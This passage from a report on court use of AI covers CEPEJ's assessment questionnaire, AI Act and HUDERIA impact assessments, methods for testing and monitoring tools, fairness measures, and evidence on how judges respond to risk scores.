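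However, Quiniou does not claim that the questionnaire revealed the French bias. The participants had already audited their systems, more or less thoroughly, and the French team noticed that its own departments had asked much the same questions before. Quiniou reports that the participants still found the questionnaire a useful addition and had no difficulty completing it.

The pilot was a weak test in two ways. First, all four systems were limited-risk and covered only three of CEPEJ's nine categories of court AI, and every country found that some questions did not suit its system. CEPEJ's advisory board explained that the questionnaire was designed mainly for high-risk AI but was tried on low-risk tools so that courts could start using it. Second, all four systems were already running or being introduced. Nobody was deciding whether or what to buy, so the pilot could not show whether a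 warning would stop a bad purchase.

Quiniou recommended trying the questionnaire on every category, especially decision support, outcome prediction and automated dispute resolution. He also suggested questions for low-risk systems and an online form that skips irrelevant questions. The revised version of June 2025 still has 29 questions for everyone, although some apply only to certain categories.

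CEPEJ does not appear to have published an assessment of a decision-support tool since then. The decisions recorded at its *46th plenary meeting* (2026) mention neither a second pilot nor another revision. CEPEJ instead encouraged creating an Observatory on AI in Justice, which would combine CEPEJ's catalogue of tools, network of national contacts and advisory board, and may need extra funding. Radu's *Best practices in promoting the use of AI applications* counts 70 decision-support tools among the 176 in the catalogue, more than in any other category.

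Researchers may fill part of this gap. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the JUDGEASSIST project aims to create "the first analytical framework" for evaluating AI that assists judicial decisions. The project description also mentions a lack of empirical insight into such tools.

### Is a self-assessment enough?

Before CEPEJ settled on a questionnaire, it considered the stricter option of certifying court AI, which Quiniou (2020) studied in *Possible introduction of a mechanism for certifying artificial intelligence tools and services*. He thought self-assessment would make suppliers more vigilant but did not seem sufficient in such a sensitive field, especially for systems that learn from data. He later wrote the questionnaire with Alexandra Tsvetkova, and then the report on its pilot, so one of the questionnaire's two authors also wrote its main published evaluation.

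The certification study described how an outsider could check many of the criteria. To look for discrimination, an assessor would change one detail at a time, such as a surname, a home address or an income, and see whether the result changed. To check a defendant's right to opt out of AI, the assessor would confirm that an objection sent the case to an ordinary court. The questionnaire covers both subjects, but a supplier can answer it without anyone repeating the tests.

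Quiniou considered several possible assessors. CEPEJ or a related institute could do the work, following the example of the Council of Europe body that sets binding quality standards for medicines. Approved private bodies could do it faster and more cheaply. Software could monitor certified systems continuously, but it would first have to be developed and proven to work. He also described a mixed approach in which the supplier assesses itself first, outside bodies check technical matters such as security, and CEPEJ concentrates on human rights. A certificate could not be permanent, because systems that learn from data keep changing.

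Compulsory certification could also have overcome the problem of trade secrets by requiring suppliers to show their source code in confidence to the certifying committee. Under a voluntary scheme, the companies with the most advanced software might have preferred to keep their secrets and do without a certificate.

CEPEJ did not pursue this plan. After the European Commission proposed compulsory procedures for high-risk AI in what became the AI Act, CEPEJ (2021) reconsidered whether a separate label would add enough to those procedures or be sustainable. It chose the questionnaire and a pilot instead. It still expected then that a program could receive a label after a thorough assessment and publication of the documents, but the current questionnaire does not mention a label.

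Without certification, a court faces no penalty for ignoring a warning. Lupo (2022), in *The ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, discusses the general criticism that "ethics has no teeth" and that organisations may adopt ethical rules to avoid legal ones. A completed questionnaire could be used in this way. A ministry might complete it after signing a contract and then announce that its system had passed a Council of Europe assessment, although CEPEJ had never seen the answers.

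Lupo also compared the Charter with a sample of 108 documents on AI ethics. Nearly 70% included assessment as a principle, 53.7% dealt with who is responsible when AI fails, and 38% dealt with involving the people with a stake in the system. He found none of these among the Charter's principles, although he noted that a self-evaluation scale accompanied it. The later questionnaire deals with assessment but still has no question about who is responsible for a mistake, or whether anyone consulted the litigants whose cases the tool will affect.

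Another weakness is how little is published. CEPEJ planned to publish a detailed description of the pilot's steps, but the published report gives each system only a page or so, and CEPEJ does not require other courts to publish their answers. A lawyer who learned from them that nobody had audited a transcription tool for dialects would have a reason to check the recording. CEPEJ's advisory board has recommended publishing evaluations before courts start using a tool.

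There are reasonable replies to these criticisms. The questionnaire costs little, and a court can use it before spending any money. Its yes-or-no format makes bids easier to compare and can start a longer discussion. CEPEJ's board describes it as a "low threshold starting point" towards a full human rights impact assessment. The French team had already asked similar questions, which also suggests that CEPEJ chose sensible ones.

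These replies are fairly convincing for a simple tool in a court with good technical staff. They are weaker for a small court that buys a complex product, because it needs the questions most but is least able to check the supplier's answers. Someone outside that court's purchasing team, from another court if necessary, should review the evidence. The court should also stop at every warning until a named official gives written reasons for continuing, and publish those reasons with the answers.

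### Article 27 of the AI Act and HUDERIA

The fundamental rights assessment that the AI Act will require from December 2027 covers different questions from a check against the Charter. Under Article 27, a public body must describe how and how often it will use a high-risk system, which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and what specific harm they may suffer. It must also describe the human oversight and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

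Much of the CEPEJ questionnaire concerns the product, whereas Article 27 is mainly about the people the product affects. For the tool that drafts default judgments, the court would have to consider consumers with unfair contracts, people who cannot read the language of the claim and tenants who have stopped opening their post. It would also need a plan for finding and reopening their cases if the drafts proved wrong. Article 27 does not require the court to examine source code or training data, and it lets the court rely on information from the supplier. A court could therefore use the supplier's answers to CEPEJ's questions in its own assessment under the Act.

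Article 27 of the EU AI Act has more legal force than the Charter, but the court still assesses itself. It must send the results to the national authority that supervises the system, and a summary goes into a public EU database. The court does not need the authority's approval before it starts using the system. The Act also forbids these authorities to interfere with courts acting in their judicial capacity, so it is unclear how firmly an authority could object to a court's assessment. Each member state decides how far its public bodies can be fined.

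HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for assessing the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, is more thorough. The Council's Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted it in November 2024. It is not binding and applies to any sector. An assessor first analyses the context to see whether the system could pose significant risks, and consults the people it may affect. The assessor then judges how likely and how serious each harm is, including how many people it would affect and whether it could be reversed, and plans how to prevent or reduce it. The assessor repeats the process as the system or its context changes.

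Consultation is probably the most useful addition for a court. A debt adviser could explain that many people who miss the deadline for a defence had telephoned the creditor and thought that was enough. The case file has no record of the call, so neither the supplier nor the judge would learn this from it. The court could then change the notice sent with the claim, which might prevent more wrong default judgments than any change to the software.

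A full HUDERIA assessment would be excessive for a tool that converts speech to text, unless the early analysis revealed a serious problem. The extra work seems justified for a tool that recommends evictions or drafts judgments. CEPEJ wants courts to coordinate HUDERIA with the assessment under Article 27, which should also save them from collecting the same facts twice.

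## Testing a tool before use and monitoring it afterwards

To find out how often a tool fails and whom its failures affect, a court has to run the tool on files for which it knows the right answer. CEPEJ's questionnaire does not measure either. Without this test, the court has little more than the supplier's word that the tool meets the Charter's principles on quality and non-discrimination.

### Choosing and marking the test files

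The test files should be closed cases from the court that will use the tool. A supplier's accuracy figure may come from tidy typed documents, while this court's post includes handwritten letters and photographs of invoices. To test the sorting tool used in the builder's claim, the court could draw 300 items at random from last year's post and add a separate batch of difficult ones, such as defences written as angry letters. The court should report the two results separately, because only the random batch shows how often the tool will fail in ordinary use.

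The supplier should not see the test files in advance, and unpublished files are best. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, gave language models only the citation of a US case and asked which of five holdings (statements of what a court decided) belonged to it. The strongest models were right about three times in four. They had evidently learned much of the case law in training, so a test on published judgments may partly measure memory.

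Some test files should not contain the answer. In Demir's main experiment, models read 5,314 passages from judgments and chose the holding for which the court had cited a case. In 1,670 of these passages, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so that the right answer was "none". Six generative models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those passages. They were mostly small, cheap models on low reasoning settings, so stronger ones may do better. A court can do the same by removing the proof of delivery from some files and checking whether the tool reports that it is missing.

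The original decision in a file may be wrong, since the judge may also have missed an unfair interest term. It is safer to have two experienced people answer each file independently and a third settle their disagreements. Whoever marks the results should not know which answers came from the tool, and should look up every source. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), researchers had language models write judgments for a Polish qualifying exam. The models cited statutes that do not exist, but the judgments looked correct at first, even to the exam jury.

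### Grading errors and measuring the human baseline

A simple count of errors gives the same weight to a misspelt street name and a missing defence. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, divide faulty legal citations into five types: the case does not exist, the name and reference belong to different cases, the page number is wrong, the quotation is inexact, or the case does not support the point. A wrong page number usually takes up a few minutes of the judge's time. A real case that does not support the point is more dangerous, because a quick search will confirm that the case exists. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that evaluators should always check whether the source supports the claim, including whether it applies in the relevant jurisdiction and at the relevant date.

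The weight a court gives each kind of error can change which tool scores better. In Demir's test, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cited a wrong holding in 18.4% of passages and needlessly sent 3.0% to a person. When Demir accepted its answer only if a second, cheaper model agreed, wrong citations fell to 9.4% but needless checks rose to 12.7%. If both errors count equally, Gemini alone does slightly better, with 21.4 penalty points per 100 passages against 22.1 for the pair. If a wrong citation counts five times as much as a needless check, the pair does much better, with 59.7 points against 95.0. Demir argues that the tool's users, not its vendor, should choose the weights. A court should therefore set them before it sees any results.

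The court also needs to know how well its own staff do on the same files. One group of clerks should process them without the tool, in the time they normally have. Another group should then process them with the tool, because the court will depend on clerks and the tool working together.

*VLAIR* (2025), by the benchmarking company Vals AI, is a good model for comparing AI tools with lawyers. The company gave 200 US legal research questions to four AI products and to lawyers who could use anything except generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians scored each anonymised answer, and a third checked every score of zero. The AI products got 74% to 78% of the available points and the lawyers got 69%. A court that saw only the AI scores might have rejected products that did better than the lawyers.

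Vals AI let suppliers withdraw from its legal research benchmark before publication, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that all the market leaders were missing from the report. A court should not let bidders withdraw in this way.

### How many files are enough?

Suppose the sorting tool makes no serious error in the 300 random files. This is encouraging, but it does not show that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no error in n files is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% gives the largest rate that the result leaves reasonably plausible:

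(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a test of 300 files finds no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, according to what statisticians call the rule of three. For a court that handles 20,000 claims a year, that means up to 200 wrong orders. One serious error in the 300 files would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%, or more than 300 orders a year.

To lower the limit to 0.1%, or 20 wrong orders, the court would need 3,000 files without a serious error. By the usual statistical standards, it would need roughly 2,300 files to show that a tool with a 1% error rate is better than clerks with a 2% rate.

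The rule applies to each group separately. If only 30 of the 300 files come from people who wrote in a second language, the true error rate for that group could be as high as about 10% even if the test finds no errors in their files. The rule is also valid only if the sample is random and the markers find every error.

Most small courts cannot mark 3,000 files, but they could pool files with neighbouring courts that use the same forms, or run the tool alongside the clerks for some months without acting on its output. If neither is possible, a court can give the tool less authority so that an undetected error does less damage.

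Someone also has to decide in advance what result is good enough. DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab's *AI for Justice* (2026), a report on Indian courts, recommends trying tools in a sandbox, first on synthetic data and then on real data, before a pilot with a fixed end date. It assigns the job of defining acceptable thresholds to vendors in one place and to the court's AI committee in another. The committee is the better choice, because a vendor has an interest in setting them low.

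### Why fairness measures conflict

For a transcription tool, a test for discrimination is fairly simple: the court compares the share of wrong words for speakers of different dialects. Risk scores are harder to test, because reasonable measures of fairness can contradict each other. Suppose a tool labels defendants as high or low risk. Four quantities describe its results for any group:

- The base rate, p, is the share of the group who reoffend.
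- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of those labelled high risk who reoffend.
- The false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of those who do not reoffend whom the tool labels high risk.
- The false-negative rate, FNR, is the share of those who reoffend whom the tool labels low risk.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that an equation connects them:

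FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

So if two groups have different base rates, a tool with the same PPV for both cannot also have the same false positive and false negative rates for both, unless it makes no false positives or never correctly labels anyone as high risk. The table shows this for two groups of 1,000 people, with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in each.

| | Group A | Group B |
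|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, labelled high risk | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone labelled high risk | 500 | 300 |
| Wrongly labelled high risk | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False-positive rate | 40% | about 17% |

In both groups, 60% of people labelled high-risk reoffend. But people who would not reoffend are more than twice as likely to get that label if they are in group A than if they are in group B.

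Changing the tool to equalise its error rates would create a different disparity. If it had a false-positive rate of 17% and a false-negative rate of 40% in both groups, 78% of the people it labelled high risk in group A would reoffend, compared with 60% in group B. A judge who read the label the same way for everyone would overestimate the risk from group B relative to group A.

This was the central issue in a 2016 dispute about COMPAS, the tool in the *Loomis* case. Reporters at ProPublica, an American news organisation, studied its scores in Broward County, Florida. They found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk, while those who did reoffend were about half as likely as their white counterparts to be rated low risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating predicted reoffending equally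 well for both groups. Other researchers defended the tool with a similar argument, that a given score meant the same likelihood of reoffending for black and white defendants.

Chouldechova reanalysed the data on 6,150 defendants and found that both sides' figures were broadly correct. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so a tool with equal predictive value for both groups would unavoidably have unequal error rates. The imbalance remained at the higher cut-off for "high risk" preferred by some critics, who thought ProPublica had set it too low.

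The base rates also need care because the data generally record new arrests or charges rather than offences. If the police watch one neighbourhood more closely, its residents will appear to reoffend more often, and a tool can predict those records accurately while reproducing their bias.

There is no mathematical answer to which measure a court should use. A judge who wants a label to mean the same thing for everyone will prefer equal predictive value. Equal false-positive rates matter more to a defendant who would not reoffend but may be jailed because of the label. When detention is at stake, the defendant's complaint seems stronger, because the person harmed would have done nothing wrong. Others will reasonably disagree, since equalising false-positive rates may require a different cut-off for each group, so that two people with the same score could get different labels.

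Choosing the cut-off is also a value judgment. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a person who reoffends costs between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as wrongly labelling someone high-risk. A court that adopts the supplier's default cut-off accepts a ratio of this kind without discussing it. A legislature or judicial council should choose the measure and the cut-off, publish its reasons and take responsibility for the people the choice disadvantages.

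### How often legal AI tools make mistakes

The best-known figures on legal research products are out of date. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested the 2024 versions of products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, and found that each gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. Lexis+ AI did best in that study, answering 65% of queries accurately, while Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that the study did not cover the companies' newer products, Protégé and CoCounsel. The newer products are not free of errors either. beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) describes *U.S. v. Farris*, an April 2026 decision in which a US appeal court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel, though one brief cannot show how common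 such errors are.

In the Vals AI test of July 2025, the AI products were 78% to 81% accurate when they gave an answer. They scored 14 points lower on average on questions that involved more than one jurisdiction. A court that often applies foreign law should therefore test a tool on those questions separately.

Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT's default models and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share that was invented or mismatched fell from about 25% in the early models to 1.23% in a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, but was 6.57% in GPT-5.1, from late 2025. The true error rates may be higher, because the researchers did not count real cases cited for points they do not support.

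That omission matters because the problem is common. Demir cites a public tracker that listed 2,203 court matters involving AI errors by October 2026. In 933 of them, someone had cited a real authority for something it does not support. The tracker counts only errors that somebody caught, so its figures do not establish an error rate.

Checking citations with another AI tool is only partly effective. Liu and colleagues inserted errors into excerpts from legal briefs and had GPT-5 look for them using search tools. It found 84.4% of the faulty citations but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers. Its overall score implies that more than half of its warnings were false, and clerks may well stop reading warnings that are so often wrong.

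There is less evidence on summaries. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a Korean test of language models on judicial tasks, asked models to assess summaries of judgments. In a case about a mortgage that was void because the person lacked the capacity to agree to it, one model accepted a summary that stated the opposite of what the supreme court had done with the lower court's ruling. Another accepted a summary that gave the right result but left out the evidence behind it. These examples don't show how often such errors occur.

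A court can test its summarisation tool by listing the facts a judge would need from each file, then counting how many of them the summary omits and how many of the summary's statements the file does not support. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) focuses on the same two kinds of error. The court should also time the checking, because CEPEJ wants a judge to verify that each summary faithfully matches the original, and the tool saves no time if this takes as long as reading the file.

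None of these studies can replace a local test. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) observes that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly, measure different tasks and tend to lag behind products that change quickly.

### Monitoring the tool in use

The most reliable way to monitor a tool is to repeat a small part of the original test. Each week, a clerk who cannot see the tool's answers could process 25 random files again. If the rate of serious errors rose to 10%, one week's check would have a 93% chance of finding at least one. At a rate of 1%, the chance would be only 22%, so the court also has to combine the weekly results over several months.

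The override rate, or how often staff change the tool's answer, is easy to collect, but a low rate may only mean that staff are not checking the answers. It becomes useful when compared with the results of the random checks. If clerks change 0.5% of the answers, always correctly, and the checks find errors in another 3%, the clerks are catching only about one error in seven.

Complaints can reveal problems that no one thought to test for. But a homeowner whose letter went to the wrong queue may never learn that software put it there, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that the tool works. The court should record each complaint by type of error and look for other cases with the same error.

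Supplier updates are a particular danger because they can change a tool's behaviour overnight. According to LLRX, answers changed even during the *Hallucination-Free?* study. Newer versions are not always better. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of academic references, found that the share of invented references fell from 45.3% to 11.4% between two small OpenAI models but rose from 48.8% to 56.8% between two small Anthropic models.

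The contract should require notice of every update and let the court keep the old version until it has repeated its test on the new one. The court also needs to record which version produced each output so that it can identify the cases a faulty update affected. A new court form or a new type of claim can also make a tool less accurate, even if the software has not changed.

The *Judicial AI Assessment Tool for Courts* gives courts a framework for assessing AI tools before use and monitoring them afterwards. DAKSH, an Indian organisation that works on judicial reform, and Digital Futures Lab, a research studio, produced it for the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) along with their report. Its four workbooks cover the court's readiness, the risks of the intended use, the product and its supplier, and monitoring. For monitoring, the court first tells the supplier that the court will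 need performance logs, documentation of the model and measurements of how the work went without AI. The court then completes a yes-or-no checklist at regular intervals, with a result of either "Proceed" or "Action Required".

If the court has to fix a problem, it must pause the tool until it has done so. If the supplier has to fix it, the instructions only require the court to seek a suitable response "in due time". This difference is a little odd, because a litigant suffers equally from both kinds of fault. UNDP's *AI for Justice* page has a better rule, which is to pause the tool whenever a problem materially affects the safeguards.

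For high-risk tools, the framework also recommends that the court proceed only if the tool scores at least 60% on the questions about the product. A tool with poor accuracy may still reach that total through good documentation, so the threshold is a weak substitute for a limit on serious errors.

A court needs its own numbers for withdrawal, and it should set them before the tool goes live, when nobody yet has a reason to defend it. For the sorting tool, they might look like this:

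| What the court sees | What it does |
|---|---|
| One default judgment against a person whose defence the tool misfiled | Stops automatic sorting of that type of document the same day and searches for similar cases |
| Two serious errors in the last 300 random checks | Suspends the tool and returns to sorting by hand |
| An update without notice | Restores the old version, or sorts by hand, until the tool passes the test again |
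| A clearly higher error rate for one group, such as people without lawyers | Has a clerk sort that group's documents until the supplier finds the cause |
| A serious error rate above the clerks' own, after enough checks to be confident | Withdraws the tool |

The limit of two errors in 300 checks is a compromise. If a tool's true error rate is 1%, a set of 300 checks has about an 80% chance of reaching the limit. If the rate is 0.1%, the chance is about 4%, so the court would seldom suspend a good tool. A limit of one error would catch more bad tools, but it would also suspend a good one about a quarter of the time.

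A named person who did not choose the tool should have the power to suspend it, because a manager who has just persuaded the court to buy it will tend to see a second error as bad luck.

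## What judges do when a tool advises them

An accurate tool may not improve decisions, because the result also depends on how the judge uses its advice. Nearly every legal and ethical rule on court AI assumes that the judge will remain in control. Researchers studying how judges respond to advice, mostly in American bail and sentencing decisions, have usually found that judges made little or uneven use of it rather than following it blindly. However, nearly all of these studies concern simple risk scores, not language models.

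Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. A judge may act on wrong advice, for example by detaining someone based on a score that a clerk calculated from another person's record. She may also miss something because the tool left it out, as when a summary omits loose tiles.

Anchoring is the tendency to make judgments too close to the first figure one sees, even if that figure is meaningless. *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) describes an experiment in which German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before sentencing a shoplifter in an imaginary case. Those who rolled a high number gave about eight months on average, compared with about five for those who rolled a low one. A judge anchored by a tool's figure may read the whole file carefully and still end up too close to it.

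Selective overriding means rejecting the tool's advice more often for some kinds of people or cases than for others. The judge may have noticed something the tool doesn't account for, such as a defendant's illness, or may be prejudiced. A court cannot tell which from the number of overrides alone.

Most of the scores in these studies are simple sums. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of American jurisdictions use, gives points for a person's age and eight facts about their criminal history. It produces one score for the risk of missing a court date, another for the risk of new crime, and a warning flag for violent crime. A local formula then turns these into a recommendation on bail.

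### Bail in Kentucky

In 2011 Kentucky made risk assessment a compulsory part of bail decisions. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), by the law professor Megan Stevenson, examined the effects in more than one million criminal cases. According to The Intercept (2020), the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months, and the increase was larger for people the tool rated as low or moderate risk. By the start of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. Stevenson's explanation was that judges "were going back to their prior ways".

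The share of defendants who got out of jail rose only slightly, presumably because many of those who no longer had to pay would have found the money anyway. Missed court dates and crime before trial also increased. Stevenson found no change in racial disparities in detention after accounting for different trends between regions.

Habit may be only part of the reason the effect faded. Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices* mentions that changes in the law gave judges more leeway to ignore the recommendations. Judges also have an incentive to be cautious. If they release someone who then commits a violent crime, newspapers may report the crime, but few people will hear about a defendant who stayed in jail unnecessarily.

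In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Alex Albright found that when a tool rated a defendant as moderate risk and recommended release, Kentucky judges were more likely to reject the recommendation if the defendant was Black. According to Stevenson, quoted in Criminal Legal News, judges took "moderate risk" to mean low risk for white defendants but a higher risk for Black defendants.

This is an example of harmful selective overriding. An audit of the tool would not have detected it, because the tool gave both defendants the same label. The finding does not necessarily contradict Stevenson's result on race, since judges can treat recommendations unequally without widening the overall gap in detention.

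New York City may have a similar problem. *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?* (Shang, 2025) cites a Data Collaborative for Justice study that found the city's judges do not follow assessment recommendations and are not consistent across races.

### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges responded to the score by giving longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter sentences to those with lower scores. But Stevenson and Doleac detected no fall in incarceration or improvement in public safety. In a 2019 version of the paper, they also reported that judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

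The longer sentences for people with higher scores could reflect either anchoring or judges' sensible use of new information. It is hard to tell which from sentencing records alone.

The results were disappointing partly because judges rejected the score's advice in systematic ways. For example, they were lenient towards young defendants, although young people are more likely to reoffend. Dyevre, whose 2026 review covers the Virginia study, adds that judges were more lenient than the tool advised towards people who were married or had a job. Judges gave Black defendants longer sentences than the advice would suggest.

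Some of these overrides can be defended. The score predicts reoffending, but a sentence also depends on how much blame a person deserves, and many people would blame a 19-year-old less than a 40-year-old for the same crime. The longer sentences for Black defendants are much harder to defend.

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. This result is uncertain because the simulation assumes that imprisoned people would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. Judges may have had good reasons for imprisoning them that the score did not include.

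The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, a report on Kentucky and Virginia, found "tremendous variation" in how closely individual judges followed the tools' recommendations. If one judge follows the score and another ignores it, the tool may make sentencing less consistent, because similar defendants' sentences will depend even more on which judge they get.

### The randomised trial in Dane County

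The strongest evidence comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where researchers ran a randomised trial of the PSA from mid-2017 until the end of 2019. Court staff calculated the score for every case that came to a first hearing after an arrest, but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence, so prosecutors could not influence which scores the judge saw. The judge then chose between cash bail and a signature bond, a signed promise to return to court.

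*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analysed preliminary data on 1,891 people. The score barely changed how often the judge granted signature bonds, from 74.8% of cases without it to 74.4% with it.

These totals don't show some changes in individual cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) later compared the judge's decisions with the tool's recommendations, including those the judge had not seen. The judge agreed with the tool in 69.9% of cases without seeing its advice and in 75.5% after seeing it, a net change of about one decision in 18. The advice made the judge stricter in some cases and more lenient in others, so the totals barely moved.

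The score may also have affected men and women differently. When the judge saw it, 16% of women had to post cash bail, compared with 21% when the judge did not. Imai and colleagues thought the score might be making the judge more lenient towards women and stricter with high-risk men, which would widen an existing gap. They found little effect on racial differences.

Nobody can observe what a defendant who had to post cash bail would have done with a signature bond, which makes it hard to measure whether the judge's decisions became more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues relied on the randomisation, which should give both halves of the trial about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. So if the judge correctly gives a signature bond to one more person in every hundred in one half than in the other, the judge must also be imposing unnecessary cash bail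 on one fewer.

Let F be the share of all defendants who receive a signature bond and then commit a new offence, and G the share who receive one and do not. The change in the judge's error rate is then

(F with the score − F without it) − (G with the score − G without it)

In the preliminary data, F fell from 22.4% to 21.3% and G rose from 52.4% to 53.1%, so the judge made slightly fewer errors with the score. An improvement of less than two percentage points could easily be due to chance in a trial of this size. Using slightly updated data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in accuracy for missed court dates, new crime or new violent crime.

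The researchers also estimated how the tool would have done without a judge. This is harder because, when the judge set cash bail and the tool would have granted a signature bond, nobody knows how the defendant would have behaved on a signature bond. The researchers therefore calculated the best and worst possible results, and found that the tool alone would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge, especially on non-white defendants.

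The comparison also depends on how bad it is to impose cash bail unnecessarily compared with wrongly granting a signature bond. For missed court dates, the judge alone did better if unnecessary cash bail counted as at least 1.63 times as bad as the other error. For violent crime, the threshold was only 0.35. The researchers tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and never found that the tool alone was clearly better.

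Llama 3, an open-source language model, did no better. The researchers gave it the same facts about each defendant and asked it to decide as a Dane County judge. It was also harsher than the real judge. The model is now old, so this is weak evidence about current systems. Neither Llama 3 nor the PSA had the police officer's account of the arrest, which the judge could read.

These results come from about 40% of the trial's cases. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) points out that a single judge handled all the cases in the original study. This judge may have been unusually good or unusually resistant to advice.

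Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) later reported the final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. The score modestly but clearly influenced decisions. Among people who scored five out of six for the risk of new crime, 45% received signature bonds when the score was available, compared with 58% when it was not. But the score did not significantly change the share of all people who committed a new offence while their case was pending, which was 28% in the group with scores and 27% in the other group. Nor did it significantly change missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

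Griffin and colleagues suggest two possible reasons, other than judges ignoring the tool, why outcomes did not improve. The PSA may not have been very good at distinguishing high-risk from low-risk people in Dane County, or bail itself may have made little difference. They estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on, say, low cash bail. If that is right, even a perfect score that judges always followed could not have prevented much crime.

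### A second trial in Utah

In Dane County the judge tended to be more lenient than the tool, but in Utah judges were much harsher. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a randomised trial of the PSA covering 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. Utah judges made this first decision from written files alone, without hearing from the defendant or any lawyers.

Judges who did not see the tool's score required cash bail against its recommendation in 52.7% of all their cases. When judges saw the score, the share fell to 46.1%. The score clearly had some influence, but judges who saw a recommendation to release someone without bail still rejected it about 72% of the time.

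Most of the time, these judges did what they would probably have done without the tool, even though they had only a short file, heard no argument, and so had little to weigh against its advice. This is good evidence against strong automation bias, at least for risk scores.

Whether the score improved judges' decisions depends on how much weight one gives to the harm of cash bail. Decisions made with the score were more lenient, so they look better the more weight this harm gets. Imai and colleagues did not try to determine the right weight.

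They also criticise risk scores for estimating only what people will do if released without bail, not whether bail would change it. Suppose two defendants each have a 40% risk of committing a new crime. If bail would deter one but not the other, it makes sense to treat them differently, although their scores are the same. A judge who departs from the score for this reason may be using it better than one who follows it.

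### What the 2026 review adds

Dyevre finds that risk tools have had modest effects at most, and he sees no sign that judges use them as a substitute for thinking. A meta-analysis of 22 observational studies in his review found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending after courts introduced such tools. But more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, so they are much weaker evidence than the two trials.

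Laboratory experiments also suggest that people are slow to change their minds. In one, participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, advice made participants' predictions more accurate, but still less accurate than the algorithm's own. The advice also affected predictions about Black and white high-risk defendants differently. Such experiments mostly use members of the public, who have less experience than judges and less reason to worry about the result.

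Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied whether 62 bail judges improved on an algorithm's recommendations by overriding them. In a 2023 version of their paper, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, they found that about 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better.

According to Dyevre, the better judges seemed to pick out the right additional facts. They were less likely to release people when there were aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, although an out-of-state address does little to predict whether someone will misbehave. The sample is small, but it suggests that a right to override the tool improves decisions only if the judge has useful information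 that the tool lacks.

Dyevre's conclusions are based on a few tools, nearly all in the United States. The field studies were designed to measure outcomes such as release and reoffending, so they provide little evidence on whether scores save judges time.

### Judges and generative AI

Generative AI could affect judges differently than a risk score does, because a judge may not notice what a summary or draft leaves out. Dyevre's review does not cover tools that generate documents, so its reassuring conclusion on automation bias should not be extended to them.

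Experiments with law students provide some evidence on accuracy and speed. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues randomly assigned students to do six legal tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview, with the legal research product Vincent AI, or without AI. Both tools significantly improved the quality of the work. They also raised productivity in five of the six tasks, by about 34% to 140% with o1-preview and 38% to 115% with Vincent AI.

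However, o1-preview also led to some invented material in the students' work, while work done with Vincent AI contained about as much as work done without AI. Both products are now old, and newer ones may do better on both counts.

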